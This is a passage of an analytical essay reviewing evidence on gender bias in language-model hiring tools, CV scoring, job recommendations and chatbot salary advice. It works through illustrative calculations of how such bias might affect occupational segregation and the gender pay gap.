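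The choice of jobs can also reverse an audit's result, so two research teams could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. With three jobs like the mechanic's and one like the secretary's, women's average gap would be −1, but it would be +1 if those numbers were swapped.

Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) also found, in an audit of more than 14,000 CVs in Mexico, that women scored lower in jobs typical of men and men in jobs typical of women.

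### From a lower score to a missed interview

A gap of 2.7 per cent matters for applicants near the pass mark but is trivial for those far above or below it. In Elass and colleagues' simulation of a first filter, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through in jobs where women hold under 10 per cent of posts.

The number of people affected by a small gap in average scores depends on how spread out the scores are. Suppose that men's and women's scores both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 15, and that the pass mark is 75. If men average 75 and women average 73, or 2.7 per cent less, half of the men pass and about 45 per cent of the women do. If the model gives most applicants similar marks, so that the standard deviation is only 5, half of the men still pass but only about 34 per cent of the women do. An auditor who reports only the average scores therefore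 doesn't tell employers how much the gap affects who passes.

The effect on segregation would still be modest. The 100 women and 100 men who apply for the two invented jobs have a dissimilarity index of 80 per cent. If 50 per cent of applicants pass when their gender is in the majority in the job, and 45.2 per cent pass when it is in the minority, the index rises to about 82 per cent among those who pass. This calculation assumes that men face the same penalty in secretarial work, and later stages of recruitment could add to the effect or undo it.

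Carrasco Farré takes the small gap seriously because software can repeat it across thousands or millions of applications. If several firms use the same model, an applicant may lose the same few points at each.

### Bias in writing the CV

Models wrote the CVs in this study as well as scoring them, so the scores reflect both how the CVs were written and how they were judged. When the prompt said that the applicant was a woman, the models emphasised friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties that rarely lead to promotion more than they did for men.

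Elass and colleagues deleted names, pronouns and other direct references to gender from the CVs, but a program trained on the remaining words could still tell 81 per cent of the time whether a model had written the CV for a woman or a man. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) rightly cautions that this doesn't show how well an employer could guess a real applicant's gender. The models had little information about the applicants and filled the CVs with generic qualities. When the prompt gave details of education and experience, the CVs for women and men became more alike.

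The researchers also separated the effect of the wording from that of the gender label. They found that a model could score an identical CV differently when they changed "woman" to "man", and that the wording the model had chosen for each gender mattered as well. With invented scores for a male-dominated job, the two effects could add up like this:

| | Labelled as a man | Labelled as a woman |
|---|---|---|
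| CV written for a man | 80 | 79 |
| CV written for a woman | 79 | 78 |

The score is a point lower one column to the right because of the label, and a point lower one row down because of the wording. A woman who has a model write her CV and then applies to a firm that screens with a model loses both points. An ordinary counterfactual audit, which puts two names on the same CV, would detect only the point lost because of the label.

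An earlier version of the project, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), already reported that the bias against women grew when models both wrote and screened applications. Applicants can limit the harm more easily at the writing stage than at screening, because they can edit their CVs before sending them.

### Recommended pay

Elass and colleagues also asked the models what to pay the applicants. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended paying women on average 1.6 per cent less than comparable men, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations where men already earn much more than women, the gap could reach about $186, or 3.7 per cent.

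A model can rate women and men equally on average and still recommend lower pay for women, because the gender differences in its pay recommendations do not cancel out as those in its scores do. An applicant may take the model's figure as a neutral estimate of what her work is worth and ask for less as a result. She could find out what it would have suggested to a man only by starting a new conversation and saying that she is a man.

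The experiment did not test whether anyone would accept the lower figure, and it did not follow any real recruitment. It used English prompts, CVs of fictional people and the American labour market.

The researchers registered their plan in May 2024, before the study, which makes it harder to look through many possible results and report the most striking one. The public entry, Elass (2024), *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, lists gender differences in the CVs and in screening rates as the main outcomes, but it doesn't say how the researchers would group the occupations. They are unlikely to have made up the grouping because the average effect was zero, though, since their 2024 results already showed larger effects in male-dominated jobs.

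### How much of the conflict the averages explain

Carrasco Farré thinks that the opposite penalties explain why earlier studies contradicted one another. They explain part of it. A simple equation separates the two things that a hiring audit can measure:

$$\text{gap}_j=a+b\,(F_j-50)$$

Here $\text{gap}_j$ is women's score minus men's in job $j$, and $F_j$ is the percentage of workers in that job who are women. The constant $a$ is the model's general tilt towards women, or towards men if it is negative. The slope $b$ is how much the gap rises with women's share of the job.

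In the example of the mechanic and the secretary, $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 0.05. If post-training raised $a$ to 3 and left $b$ alone, women would lead by one point among mechanics and by five among secretaries. If $a$ were −3, women would trail by five points among mechanics and by one among secretaries. All three models are equally stereotyped, because each scores women four points better, relative to men, as secretaries than as mechanics. An audit that reports only one average across jobs can't detect this stereotyping, and its result depends on $a$ and on which jobs the researchers picked.

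| Audit | What the system did | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Ranked CVs by similarity to an advert | Men ahead in 14 of 27 tests, women in 3 |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Chose a man or a woman, without CVs | Women got 1.4 to 87.3% of callbacks, depending on the model |
| VoxDev | Scored CVs from 0 to 100 | Women slightly ahead |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Assessed applications for teaching jobs | Women slightly ahead |
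| Rozado | Chose between two CVs | Women won 56.9% of choices |
| Wang and colleagues | Made hiring decisions | Women selected 13% more often |
| Elass and colleagues | Scored CVs that models had written | Almost equal |

A positive slope appeared in India, Mexico and the United States, with different models and tasks, so it is probably the most dependable finding in this research. The preference for men or women differs enormously from one audit to the next. For the same adverts, one model gives women 87.3 per cent of callbacks and another gives them 1.4 per cent. Opposite penalties can't explain that difference. They also can't easily explain Wang and colleagues' result, which covers 177 occupations rather than a handful of female-dominated ones.

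The difference between Wang's result and Elass's is the most puzzling, because both teams tested recent models on a wide range of American jobs. It may arise because Wang and colleagues changed only the demographic details, whereas the applicants in Elass's study had CVs that the models had written for their gender. If a model favoured applicants labelled as women but wrote weaker CVs for them, the two effects could cancel out. The different instructions and sets of models could also be responsible. Only an experiment that ran both designs on the same models would settle the question.

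The slope supports the entrenchment view, since an employer who relied on such scores would reject somewhat more of the women who apply to be mechanics and of the men who apply to be secretaries. The tilt in Rozado's and Wang's audits supports the over-correction view. Carrasco Farré describes the models as a mirror of the labour market, which sounds like the reflection view. But a screening tool is supposed to compare applicants, and the share of women among mechanics is no good reason to mark down a woman whose CV is identical to a man's.

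### Other explanations for the conflict

The size of the measured preference depends largely on whether the model scores candidates or has to choose between them. When Rozado had models rate the CVs one at a time, women's average score was only negligibly higher. A forced choice between two equally good candidates turns a tiny preference into a visible one. If a model's scores for the same CV varied randomly with a standard deviation of three points, and women got an average bonus of three-quarters of a point out of 100, the woman would come out ahead in 57 per cent of pairs, almost exactly what Rozado found.

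Both kinds of test resemble real hiring decisions. A recruiter who compares two finalists faces something like the forced choice, and a firm that rejects everyone below 60 points uses scores. But a 57 per cent win rate for women in forced choices doesn't mean that their scores are anything like 14 per cent higher. The type of test can't explain which sex the models favour, since they favoured men in Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's forced choice and women in Rozado's.

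The order of the candidates is a more serious source of error. In Rozado's comparisons, the models chose the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5 per cent of the time. Combined with women's overall win rate, this implies that women won about 70 per cent of the choices when they came first and only 43 per cent when they came second. Rozado put each gender first equally often, which cancelled out the effect of order. An auditor who always put the man first would have concluded that the same models favour men. Order also affects applicants of both genders when an employer pastes in applications as they arrived.

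Researchers also signal gender in different ways, such as by stating it explicitly or using a first name. A first name can also suggest age, class and ethnicity, so "Emily" and "Thomas" may differ in more than gender. When Elass and colleagues replaced the explicit statement with a name, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT 5.4 did the opposite. When Rozado added an explicit gender line to the names, the preference for women increased. A clearer signal may strengthen a model's existing tendency, whichever gender it favours, but two studies are limited evidence for this.

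Older models are more likely to favour men, which fits the change in the results of Elass's project. The 2024 abstract says that models "discriminate against women" and does not mention any advantage in female-dominated jobs, whereas the newer models favoured neither sex on average. The project's methods may also have changed over those two years.

The models' age can't be the whole explanation, because audits of the same old model have also produced different results. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured men in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, but it was also one of the five models in An and colleagues' study, where women did better. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two audits of the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias in résumé screening. The other found neither, but did find bias over pregnancy and political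 affiliation. Since both audits tested the same model, the difference must come from the CVs, the instructions or the analysis.

### From a model to recruitment software

The audits tested language models rather than the hiring products that employers buy. A vendor adds its own instructions, scoring rules and filters, and may delete names before the model processes the CV. Any of these could change the result, since the order of two candidates or the wording of a prompt can affect it substantially. Most vendors keep their systems proprietary, so outside researchers usually can't run the same tests on them, a problem the Brookings article also raises.

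The campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms. In *Humanless Resources*, published in July 2026, it reports that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts, and that the platforms offered little or no explanation for the scores. Such inconsistency would make a small gender audit unreliable, though the investigation did not itself test for gender bias. Suppose that repeated scores for the same CV have a standard deviation of five points and that a tool takes two points off for women. A woman who submitted her CV once under her own name and once under a man's would still get the higher score under her own name about 39 per cent of the time.

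The group also found that generic CVs written by AI scored higher than CVs written by people, even though the AI versions lacked obvious information. If that is common, applicants have a good reason to use a model to write their CVs. More women would then submit the helpful, friendly descriptions that Elass and colleagues found, and a screening tool could still give them lower scores for that wording even if their names were hidden.

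An audit of a deployed tool would also have to look at each job separately. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found racial disparities in real hiring data for particular positions that disappeared when they combined all the positions, so this problem isn't confined to gender or to invented CVs. Testing job by job takes far more data. With the noisy tool above, an auditor would need about 100 scores for each gender to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a two-point gap in one job, or nearly 20,000 scores for 98 occupations.

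## What has been observed in real recruitment

A test with invented applicants can show that screening software marks down women who apply to be mechanics, but the recruiters it replaces may have done the same. The software's effect is the difference between its decisions and theirs. Suppose it makes women two percentage points less likely than equally qualified men to get an interview for a mechanic's job. That narrows the gap by one point if the firm's recruiters had put women three points behind, but creates a two-point gap if they had treated women and men alike.

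### How human employers treat women and men

Galos and Coppock (2023) reanalysed experiments, going back to 1983, in which researchers sent employers matched applications under women's and men's names. They found that a woman's name lowered the chance of a reply in male-dominated occupations, which tend to pay better, and raised it in female-dominated ones. Language models show the same pattern across occupations.

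Schaerer and colleagues (2023) pooled 85 experiments from 1976 to 2020, covering 361,645 applications, to see how the results changed over time. Employers' preference for men in male-dominated and mixed jobs disappeared, and from 2009 it reversed slightly. The bias against men in female-dominated jobs stayed about the same throughout.

The two studies agree about female-dominated jobs but not about male-dominated ones, perhaps because Galos and Coppock's averages include the older experiments. The disagreement matters for judging software because, if employers today no longer penalise women in male-dominated jobs, a model that does so would bring back a bias that had largely disappeared. Both studies measure only employers' first replies, not later interviews, job offers or promotions.

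Using the same straight line as for the audits, with a general tilt $a$ and a slope $b$, the effect of replacing recruiters (H) with a tool (T) on women's relative chances in job $j$ is

$$(a_T-a_H)+(b_T-b_H)(F_j-50)$$

where $F_j$ is the percentage of workers in the job who are women. A tool with a stereotyped slope could still reduce occupational segregation if the recruiters' slope was steeper. Most audits of language models measure only $a_T$ or $b_T$.

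### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon built and abandoned the best-known biased hiring tool. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in October 2018, citing five people familiar with the project, that a team had been working since 2014 on software that rated candidates from one to five stars. The developers trained it on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men.

By 2015 Amazon had realised that its recruitment software was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The software marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. The developers made the software neutral towards particular terms but couldn't be sure that it wouldn't learn to use others. The software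 also often recommended unqualified people almost at random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

Reuters reported that recruiters looked at the recommendations of Amazon's recruiting software but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Neither account shows that the software turned women away, although the story is often told that way. Nobody has published the size of the software's penalty against women or a count of women who missed an interview because of it.

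The usual explanation, that most of the training résumés came from men, is also incomplete. If 200 of 1,000 past applicants were women and the firm hired one in ten of each gender, women would make up 20 per cent of both applicants and hires, and the word "women's" would not help predict who was hired. The word would count against an applicant if the firm had hired women at a lower rate than men, or if the software compared a wider pool of candidates with past recruits who were mostly men. It isn't clear from the public account which of these happened.

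The tool processed language, but it weighed individual terms and learned from one company's records. A current language model learns from a huge range of text and then goes through post-training, so the case is little guide to how a chatbot would score the same résumé. It is still good evidence that deleting an applicant's name and gender may not remove bias.

### Software and recruiters scoring the same applicants

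The most direct evidence on language technology comes from Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. In 2024 they advertised real US jobs for a programmer, a web designer and a content creator, and received 3,296 applications. About a thousand applicants completed a recorded interview. Professional recruiters scored the interviews, and so did commercial software from a platform that most of America's largest companies use.

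The software transcribes the answers and scores only the text. It uses RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and a scoring model trained on more than 125,000 interviews that experts had rated. It doesn't get the applicant's gender or résumé.

The software scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men. The recruiters scored women 0.11 standard deviations lower than men, but that difference could be due to chance. If scores follow bell curves, the software rated the average woman above about 60 per cent of men, and the recruiters rated her above about 45 per cent. Shortlists based on the software's scores contained over 10 percentage points more women.

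The women and men gave different answers, so this isn't a counterfactual audit. The women may have given better answers, or the software may have favored the way they expressed themselves. The recruiters also watched or listened to the interviews, so voice or appearance may have influenced them.

Avery, Ip and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later to compare the usefulness of the software's and the recruiters' scores. The software's scores were generally at least twice as good at predicting who had found a new job, left unemployment or reached a senior position. These outcomes are an imperfect measure of ability because they depend on other employers, who may be biased themselves. But if those employers favoured men, that should have helped the recruiters' predictions rather than the software's.

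Employers rarely leave the whole decision to software, so it also matters how people respond to its scores. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) asked 507 technology workers, most with hiring experience, to assess real applicants for a web developer job. When the assessors saw names, they gave women 71.6 points out of 100 and men 74.5. When the names were hidden, women and men scored about the same. When the assessors saw both names and scores from AI software, which had rated the women's and men's written answers about equally, the gap shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant.

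It is less certain that the AI scores caused the gap to shrink. After adjusting for applicants' qualifications, the researchers found a gap of 3.0 points without the AI scores and 0.4 with them, but the margin of error on the difference between the two is about four points. The assessors clearly took notice of the AI scores, which averaged only 31, because their own average fell from 73 to 56 when they could see them. This supports the assumption, shared by the entrenchment and over-correction views, that employers act on what software produces.

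### Whether AI assessment puts applicants off

The earlier evidence that AI assessment can encourage women to complete applications for technology jobs came from recruitment for this same web developer job. The researchers invited all 726 people who had expressed interest to answer interview questions in writing. They told a random group that AI software would evaluate their answers, and told the others that a hiring team would.

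| Evaluator | Women who completed the application | Men who completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring team | 52% | 60% |
| AI software | 69% | 48% |

Women's share of completed applications rose from 22 to 29 per cent, but this increase could be due to chance. The sample contained few women, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on their completion rate runs from about 2 to 33 percentage points. In a separate survey of technology workers, women were 12 percentage points more likely to expect bias from human evaluators than from AI.

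The later interview experiment did not find the same reaction. Of the applicants who only had to confirm that they were still interested, 85 per cent did so. Of those invited to a live online interview, 68 per cent completed it, compared with 40 per cent of those invited to a recorded one. Recording the interview deterred women more than men, and women were 5 percentage points less likely to finish. Some applicants were told that AI would assess the recording and others that people would, but this made little difference to completion for women or men.

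In a follow-up survey, people who imagined a recorded interview thought more applicants had been invited and that the process was less fair. An employer who adopts both recorded interviews and AI scoring may therefore lose some women at the interview stage and gain some on the shortlist.

Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, found that AI evaluation deterred both women and men from applying, though in an online experiment rather than real hiring. The 1,191 British participants did arithmetic tasks and wrote a short application about their motivation, their strategy and how well they had done. They then decided whether to apply under four arrangements: a human evaluator, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a human advised by GPT-4o, and GPT-4o advised by a human. Participants who applied received £16 if their application ranked first of four and nothing otherwise,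 while those who did not apply received £4. Participants who cared only about average earnings should therefore have applied if they thought their chance of ranking first was above 25 per cent.

When GPT-4o replaced the human evaluator, the share of women who applied fell from 33.4 to 28.8 per cent, and the share of men from 33.1 to 30.0 per cent. The fall was 1.4 points larger for women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a pool with equal numbers of women and men, women's share of applicants would fall only from 50.2 to 49.0 per cent. When a human made the final decision with advice from GPT-4o, neither group's application rate fell significantly.

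The fall came mainly from people who had avoided competition in an earlier task. The women among them underestimated their chances with GPT-4o. It gave them the highest average scores of any group, but only 19 per cent of them applied when it was the sole evaluator.

Applicants' reactions to AI assessment probably depend on what they expect from human evaluators. Women applying for a technology job may have good reason to worry about a male-dominated hiring team. The British participants seem to have been less concerned about sex discrimination, since hiding their gender from the evaluators had no effect on whether they applied. The experiments also used different software in different years, so none gives a general figure for how AI assessment changes the make-up of an applicant pool.

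### Screening by games

The largest study of hiring software in routine use hardly involves language. Bommasani and colleagues obtained about four million applications, submitted between 2018 and 2022, from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. If most of those staff are men, the model could learn to favour men, which is one possible explanation of what happened at Amazon. Pymetrics tried to prevent this by adjusting its models.

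The models recommended 55.1 per cent of women's applications and 55.7 per cent of men's. The researchers also checked individual jobs using an American guideline that flags a job when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's and the difference is statistically significant. The test flagged 17 positions for a disparity against women, or 1.75 per cent of those with enough data, and one for a disparity against men. By comparison, 10.6 per cent of positions were flagged for a disparity against Black applicants.

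This is reassuring about large gender gaps, but smaller gaps can still meet the guideline. In the simulation by Elass and colleagues, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass a first filter in heavily male jobs. If 50 per cent of men and 45.2 per cent of women passed, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's would be 0.90, well above the guideline's minimum. More than half of the applicants also had no recorded gender.

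The data support the worry that shared software can disadvantage the same applicants at one employer after another. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent were not recommended for any of them, a higher share than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

### Job-board recommendations

Software also influences which vacancies people see before they apply. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, created 2,240 fictitious profiles on China's four largest job boards in 2020 and 2021. The profiles came in pairs that listed the same desired type of job, industry and city and differed only in gender and name.

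On average, 87.6 per cent of the adverts were the same for both profiles. The table compares the jobs recommended to women with those recommended to men, first for the adverts that only one of the pair saw and then for all the recommendations:

| | Adverts only one profile saw | All recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1.5% lower | 0.2% lower |
| Experience requested | 7.2% less | 0.9% less |
| Stereotypically female wording | 0.58 standard deviations more | 0.07 more |
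| Stereotypically male wording | 0.13 standard deviations less | 0.02 less |

Women saw more adverts that asked for patience, carefulness or a certain appearance, and more that offered flexible hours. Men saw more that mentioned leadership, night work or working under pressure.

The researchers collected the first recommendations as soon as each profile went public, before the fictitious applicant had applied for anything or any recruiter could react. The gaps in wording and experience were already about as large as in the experiment as a whole, although the pay gap was not yet statistically significant. The boards must therefore have been matching profiles to adverts partly by declared gender, which Chinese rules allowed.

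The profiles were then used to apply for the jobs the boards recommended. Over the following weeks, the gap in female wording grew from about 0.04 to 0.10 standard deviations, probably because the algorithms also responded to recruiters' interest and the profiles' applications. This is a small feedback loop of the kind the entrenchment view predicts, though real jobseekers could break it by ignoring recommendations that don't suit them.

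The study is only moderately informative about language technology. The boards may have learned from text to associate "patient" with women, or they may have used a simpler rule about gender, and an outside auditor can't tell which. The design also couldn't detect much steering between occupations, because both profiles in a pair specified the same one. Sending a female software engineer to a slightly different software job barely changes the dissimilarity index. A chatbot could do much more to steer a teenager who has no occupation in mind.

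### Who sees an advert

On social media, a job advert can reach more men than women even if the employer wants everyone to see it. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a gender-neutral advert for careers in science and technology on Facebook in 191 countries, and it reached over 20 per cent more men. The likely reason, as Zhang and Kuhn (2024) explain in an earlier version of their paper, is that retailers pay more to reach women, so a system that looks for the cheapest views shows the job advert to more men. This happens without any association between science and men, and it doesn't happen on job boards, where job adverts don't compete with retailers' adverts.

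Advertising prices can't easily explain why adverts for typically female jobs go mostly to women. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Meta, Facebook's owner, had discriminated by gender in how it showed job adverts, and France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion later that year. Neither decision is binding. A system that predicts who will click could produce this pattern from users' past behaviour, without processing the advert's wording, so these cases provide the least evidence about language technology.

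### Data that would measure a tool's effect

None of these studies tracked how women's and men's employment changed when a firm replaced its recruiters' judgement with a language model's. Bommasani and colleagues had data on which applicants the software recommended, but not on whom the employers hired. Avery, Ip and colleagues had recruiters' and software's scores for the same people, along with data on those people's careers, but the shortlists they compared were hypothetical.

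To measure the effect, an employer could randomly assign vacancies to ordinary screening or to screening with the tool. For every applicant, including those rejected, researchers would need to know their gender and qualifications, the tool's score and what the recruiter did with it, and whether the applicant got an interview, an offer and the job, and at what pay. They would have to analyse male-dominated and female-dominated jobs separately, since opposite effects could cancel out in the combined results.

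Judging whether the tool picked better workers is harder, because nobody can observe how rejected applicants would have performed. To find out, the employer would have to interview, and sometimes hire, a few randomly chosen people whom the tool had scored badly.

A single firm would rarely be large enough for a study to detect the tool's effect on hiring. Suppose women make up 20 per cent of hires for male-dominated jobs under ordinary screening, and the tool lowers this to 18 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, researchers would need about 6,000 hires with the tool and 6,000 without it. If every vacancy led to five interviews, they could look for the same change among interviewees instead. That would take about 1,200 vacancies in each group, or somewhat more because applicants for the same job compete with one another. Software vendors have enough clients to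 reach these numbers, but employers usually own the records of interviews, offers and pay, so a study would need the cooperation of both.

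## How large an effect on pay could be

Stereotyped software could widen the pay gap by lowering women's pay within a job or by moving women into jobs that pay less. Studies have measured what pay chatbots advise women and men to ask for and how screening models score them, but none of them measured an effect on the pay gap. Any estimate of that effect depends on assumptions about how many people use such software and act on its output.

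### What chatbots tell people to ask for

For *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, R. Stuart Geiger and colleagues asked four versions of ChatGPT in June 2024 what opening salary to propose for a recent graduate joining Google as a programme manager in the San Francisco Bay Area. They sent each version 98,800 prompts that varied the graduate's pronouns, university and degree subject. When the graduate asked, all four versions suggested about $1,000, or 1 per cent, more for "he/him" than for "she/her". When the employer asked, no version gave significantly different figures for "he" and "she".

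The degree subject mattered far more. For the same job, the models suggested an average of about $12,000 more for a computer science graduate than for a nursing graduate.

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues asked four models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus) what salary a user should request in Denver. The jobs were junior and senior "specialist" posts in business administration, engineering, law, medicine and social sciences. In some cases the models suggested substantially lower salaries to women than to men.

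In the study's main result, 111 of 400 comparisons (28 per cent) showed a statistically significant difference. But only 40 compared women with men. The rest compared ethnic groups or types of migrant, so the total doesn't show how often gender mattered. Sorokovikova and colleagues point out that a chatbot with a memory may already have information about a user's gender from earlier conversations, even if she doesn't mention it when she asks about pay.

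The most recent of these tests, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026), found larger gaps. The researchers first sent 6,000 open-ended requests for negotiation advice from imaginary marketing managers, IT managers and management consultants aged 35 or 45. Stating that the user was a man raised the suggested salary by an average of $2,408.

They then signalled gender only through names and pronouns in 80,000 requests to four newer models. All four suggested higher salaries for men, but the gap ranged from $1,594 for Llama 3.3 to $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. Those two gaps would be 0.8 and 8 per cent of a $200,000 salary. The average gap was $5,820, but without Claude it falls to roughly $2,450, close to the result of the first test.

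Born and colleagues also had the models rank 25 things a candidate might negotiate. The models ranked remote work, parental leave and reduced hours higher for women, and company shares, relocation assistance and salary increases higher for men. The prompts didn't mention children or preferences.

Employers can also ask a model what salary to offer. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven older models on 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns. The models were 14 per cent more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés, but most of them offered women less pay. GPT-4 and Gemini did not follow this pattern. The largest pay gap was 11 cents on the dollar, for one model hiring consultants. Across all industries, the gap was under 3 cents.

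### Whether a suggested figure changes real pay

The best evidence that a suggested salary can change what employers offer comes from Hired.com, an American recruitment platform for technology jobs. Candidates state the salary they want, and firms see that figure before inviting them to interview and bidding a salary. Roussille (2024), in *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality*, found that women asked for 2.9 per cent less than men with comparable résumés, and that firms bid 2.2 per cent less for them. Among candidates who asked for the same salary, the gap in bids disappeared.

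In mid-2018 the platform began filling in the salary box for some candidates with the median bid for people with the same job title, location and experience. Candidates could change the number. Roussille compared software engineers in San Francisco before and after the change. Women asked for 3.2 per cent more and firms bid 2.6 per cent more for them, while men's figures hardly moved, so the gender gaps in asking salaries and bids both closed. Women didn't receive noticeably fewer bids as a result.

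The platform hadn't told firms about the new box, so the firms were probably responding to the higher requests. Across groups of candidates, a 1 per cent higher request led to a bid about 0.9 per cent higher. The effect on final salaries is much less certain, because only 2,476 of the observations ended in a job offer and the margin of error is plus or minus about seven percentage points. Technology firms were also short of staff at the time. An employer with a fixed pay scale would have less reason to respond to a request.

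This shows that a suggested figure can raise offers, but it doesn't directly show that a low one would reduce them. It probably would if it lowered the candidate's request, because bids are linked to requests. But candidates didn't just copy the platform's number. Roussille thinks it corrected women's mistaken beliefs about the market, which would explain why men barely reacted. A woman who knows what her job pays may ignore a chatbot that suggests too little, while one who doesn't know can't easily tell that the figure is low.

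How a chatbot suggests a salary may also matter. Hired.com had earlier tried showing candidates a range of salaries, after finding that women asked for less than comparable men 69 per cent of the time, according to Quartz's *A website had a novel idea to fix the gender pay gap*. Newser's *Will More Data Narrow the Wage Gap?* (2017) reports that women placed themselves in the lower half of the range and men in the upper half. A chatbot that gave everyone the same range could therefore leave the gap between women's and men's salary requests unchanged.

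### Illustration 1: lower offers for the same job

The models that Elass and colleagues tested recommended 1.6 per cent less for women than for comparable men. Suppose that a fifth of women's job offers involve such advice, that people follow it in half of those cases, and that pay changes by the full amount. Women's average pay then falls by

$$1.6\% \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.16\%$$

In the EU, the raw gender pay gap would rise from 11.1 to 11.24 per cent. In the United States, women's median weekly pay would fall by 0.16 per cent, or about $1.80, compared with an existing gap of $224 a week between women and men. This small effect would take years to appear in full, because people negotiate a new salary only occasionally.

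The result changes in proportion to each assumption:

| Shortfall in the advice | Offers that involve it | Cases in which people follow it | Fall in women's average pay | EU pay gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 5% | 25% | 0.02% | 11.12% |
| 1.6% | 20% | 50% | 0.16% | 11.24% |
| 3.7% | 20% | 50% | 0.37% | 11.43% |
| 8% | 20% | 50% | 0.80% | 11.81% |
| 1.6% | 100% | 100% | 1.60% | 12.52% |

Elass and colleagues' figure of 3.7 per cent is for occupations where men already earn much more, and the 8 per cent is Claude's gap on a $200,000 salary. Even if every offer involved the average advice and everyone followed it, the EU gender pay gap would rise by less than 1.5 percentage points.

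An average also doesn't show how unevenly the loss is distributed. A woman earning $60,000 who follows the advice loses $960 a year, while nine out of ten women lose nothing.

The calculation assumes that women would otherwise have asked for as much as men, but on Hired.com they asked for 2.9 per cent less. If a woman who would have done the same follows a chatbot's advice to ask for 1.6 per cent less than a man, she asks for about 1.3 per cent more than she would have on her own. With the same use and uptake, women's average pay would rise by about 0.13 per cent. A chatbot that advises women to ask for less than men can therefore still narrow the pay gap, if the women who use it would otherwise have asked for even less.

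Advice about working hours could affect pay more than the salary figure. If a chatbot persuaded one woman in 100 to work a shorter week for 20 per cent less per hour, as in the invented law firm, women's average hourly pay would fall by 0.2 per cent, more than in the first calculation. Born and colleagues didn't test whether users follow the priorities the models suggested, so one in 100 is a guess.

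### Illustration 2: fewer women in a male-dominated job

In Elass and colleagues' simulated first filter, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass in heavily male jobs. If 80 of 1,000 applicants for such jobs are women, and 50 per cent of the men and 45.2 per cent of the women pass, 460 men and 36 women remain. Women's share falls from 8 per cent of applicants to about 7.3 per cent of those who pass.

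The effect of this on pay depends on what the jobs pay. An economy might have 500 women and 500 men, with 200 of them working in heavily male jobs at €25 an hour and the rest earning €20. If women's share of the better-paid jobs falls from 8 to 7.3 per cent, between one and two women swap places with men. The pay gap then rises from 7.69 to 7.82 per cent, about as small an increase as in the first illustration.

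That estimate is generous because it assumes that every worker in those jobs got in through a biased filter and that the jobs pay well. Many heavily male jobs, such as driving, don't pay much more than the jobs women would do instead, so a biased filter for them would hardly change the pay gap.

A stricter filter would reduce women's share more. If scores follow bell curves and the firm keeps only the top tenth of the men, about 8 per cent of the women pass, given the same difference in scores. Women's share of those who pass then falls from 8 to 6.5 per cent.

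The direction of the effect is also uncertain. If the women had the 13 per cent advantage that Wang and colleagues measured, 56.5 per cent of them would pass instead of 45.2 per cent. Their share would rise from 8 to 8.9 per cent, and the pay gap would shrink.

Someone who misses an interview also loses a job only if the interview would have led to an offer. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) cites Jarosch and Pilossoph, who found that large gaps in callbacks needn't produce equally large gaps in finding work. But it also cites a model by Lanning in which hiring discrimination does create wage gaps. For example, a woman who expects few interviews might accept her first offer even if the pay is poor.

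### Many applications and a whole career

Repetition doesn't always make a small bias larger. If each application is independent, a man with a 50 per cent chance of passing each filter needs two applications on average to get through one, and a woman with a 45.2 per cent chance needs 2.2. Over ten applications, both have a better than 99 per cent chance of passing at least once. The woman spends more time applying and has somewhat less choice of employer, but the bias rarely makes her fail every filter. If every employer used the same model, though, a woman just below the pass mark could fail everywhere.

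The bias builds up when people have to pass one filter to reach the next, as with successive promotions. If women start as 8 per cent of candidates, and 45.2 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men pass each round, women make up 6 per cent of those left after three rounds and 5 per cent after five. Nobody has shown that employers use language models this way at every stage of a career, and human managers may correct the bias at some stages or add to it at others.

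Born and colleagues point out that a small difference in starting salary can compound through percentage raises. Suppose a man starts on $60,000 and a woman on 1.6 per cent less, and both get a 3 per cent raise every year for 40 years. The difference grows from $960 in the first year to about $3,040 in the last, and adds up to roughly $72,000. As a percentage of his pay, the gap stays at 1.6 per cent throughout.

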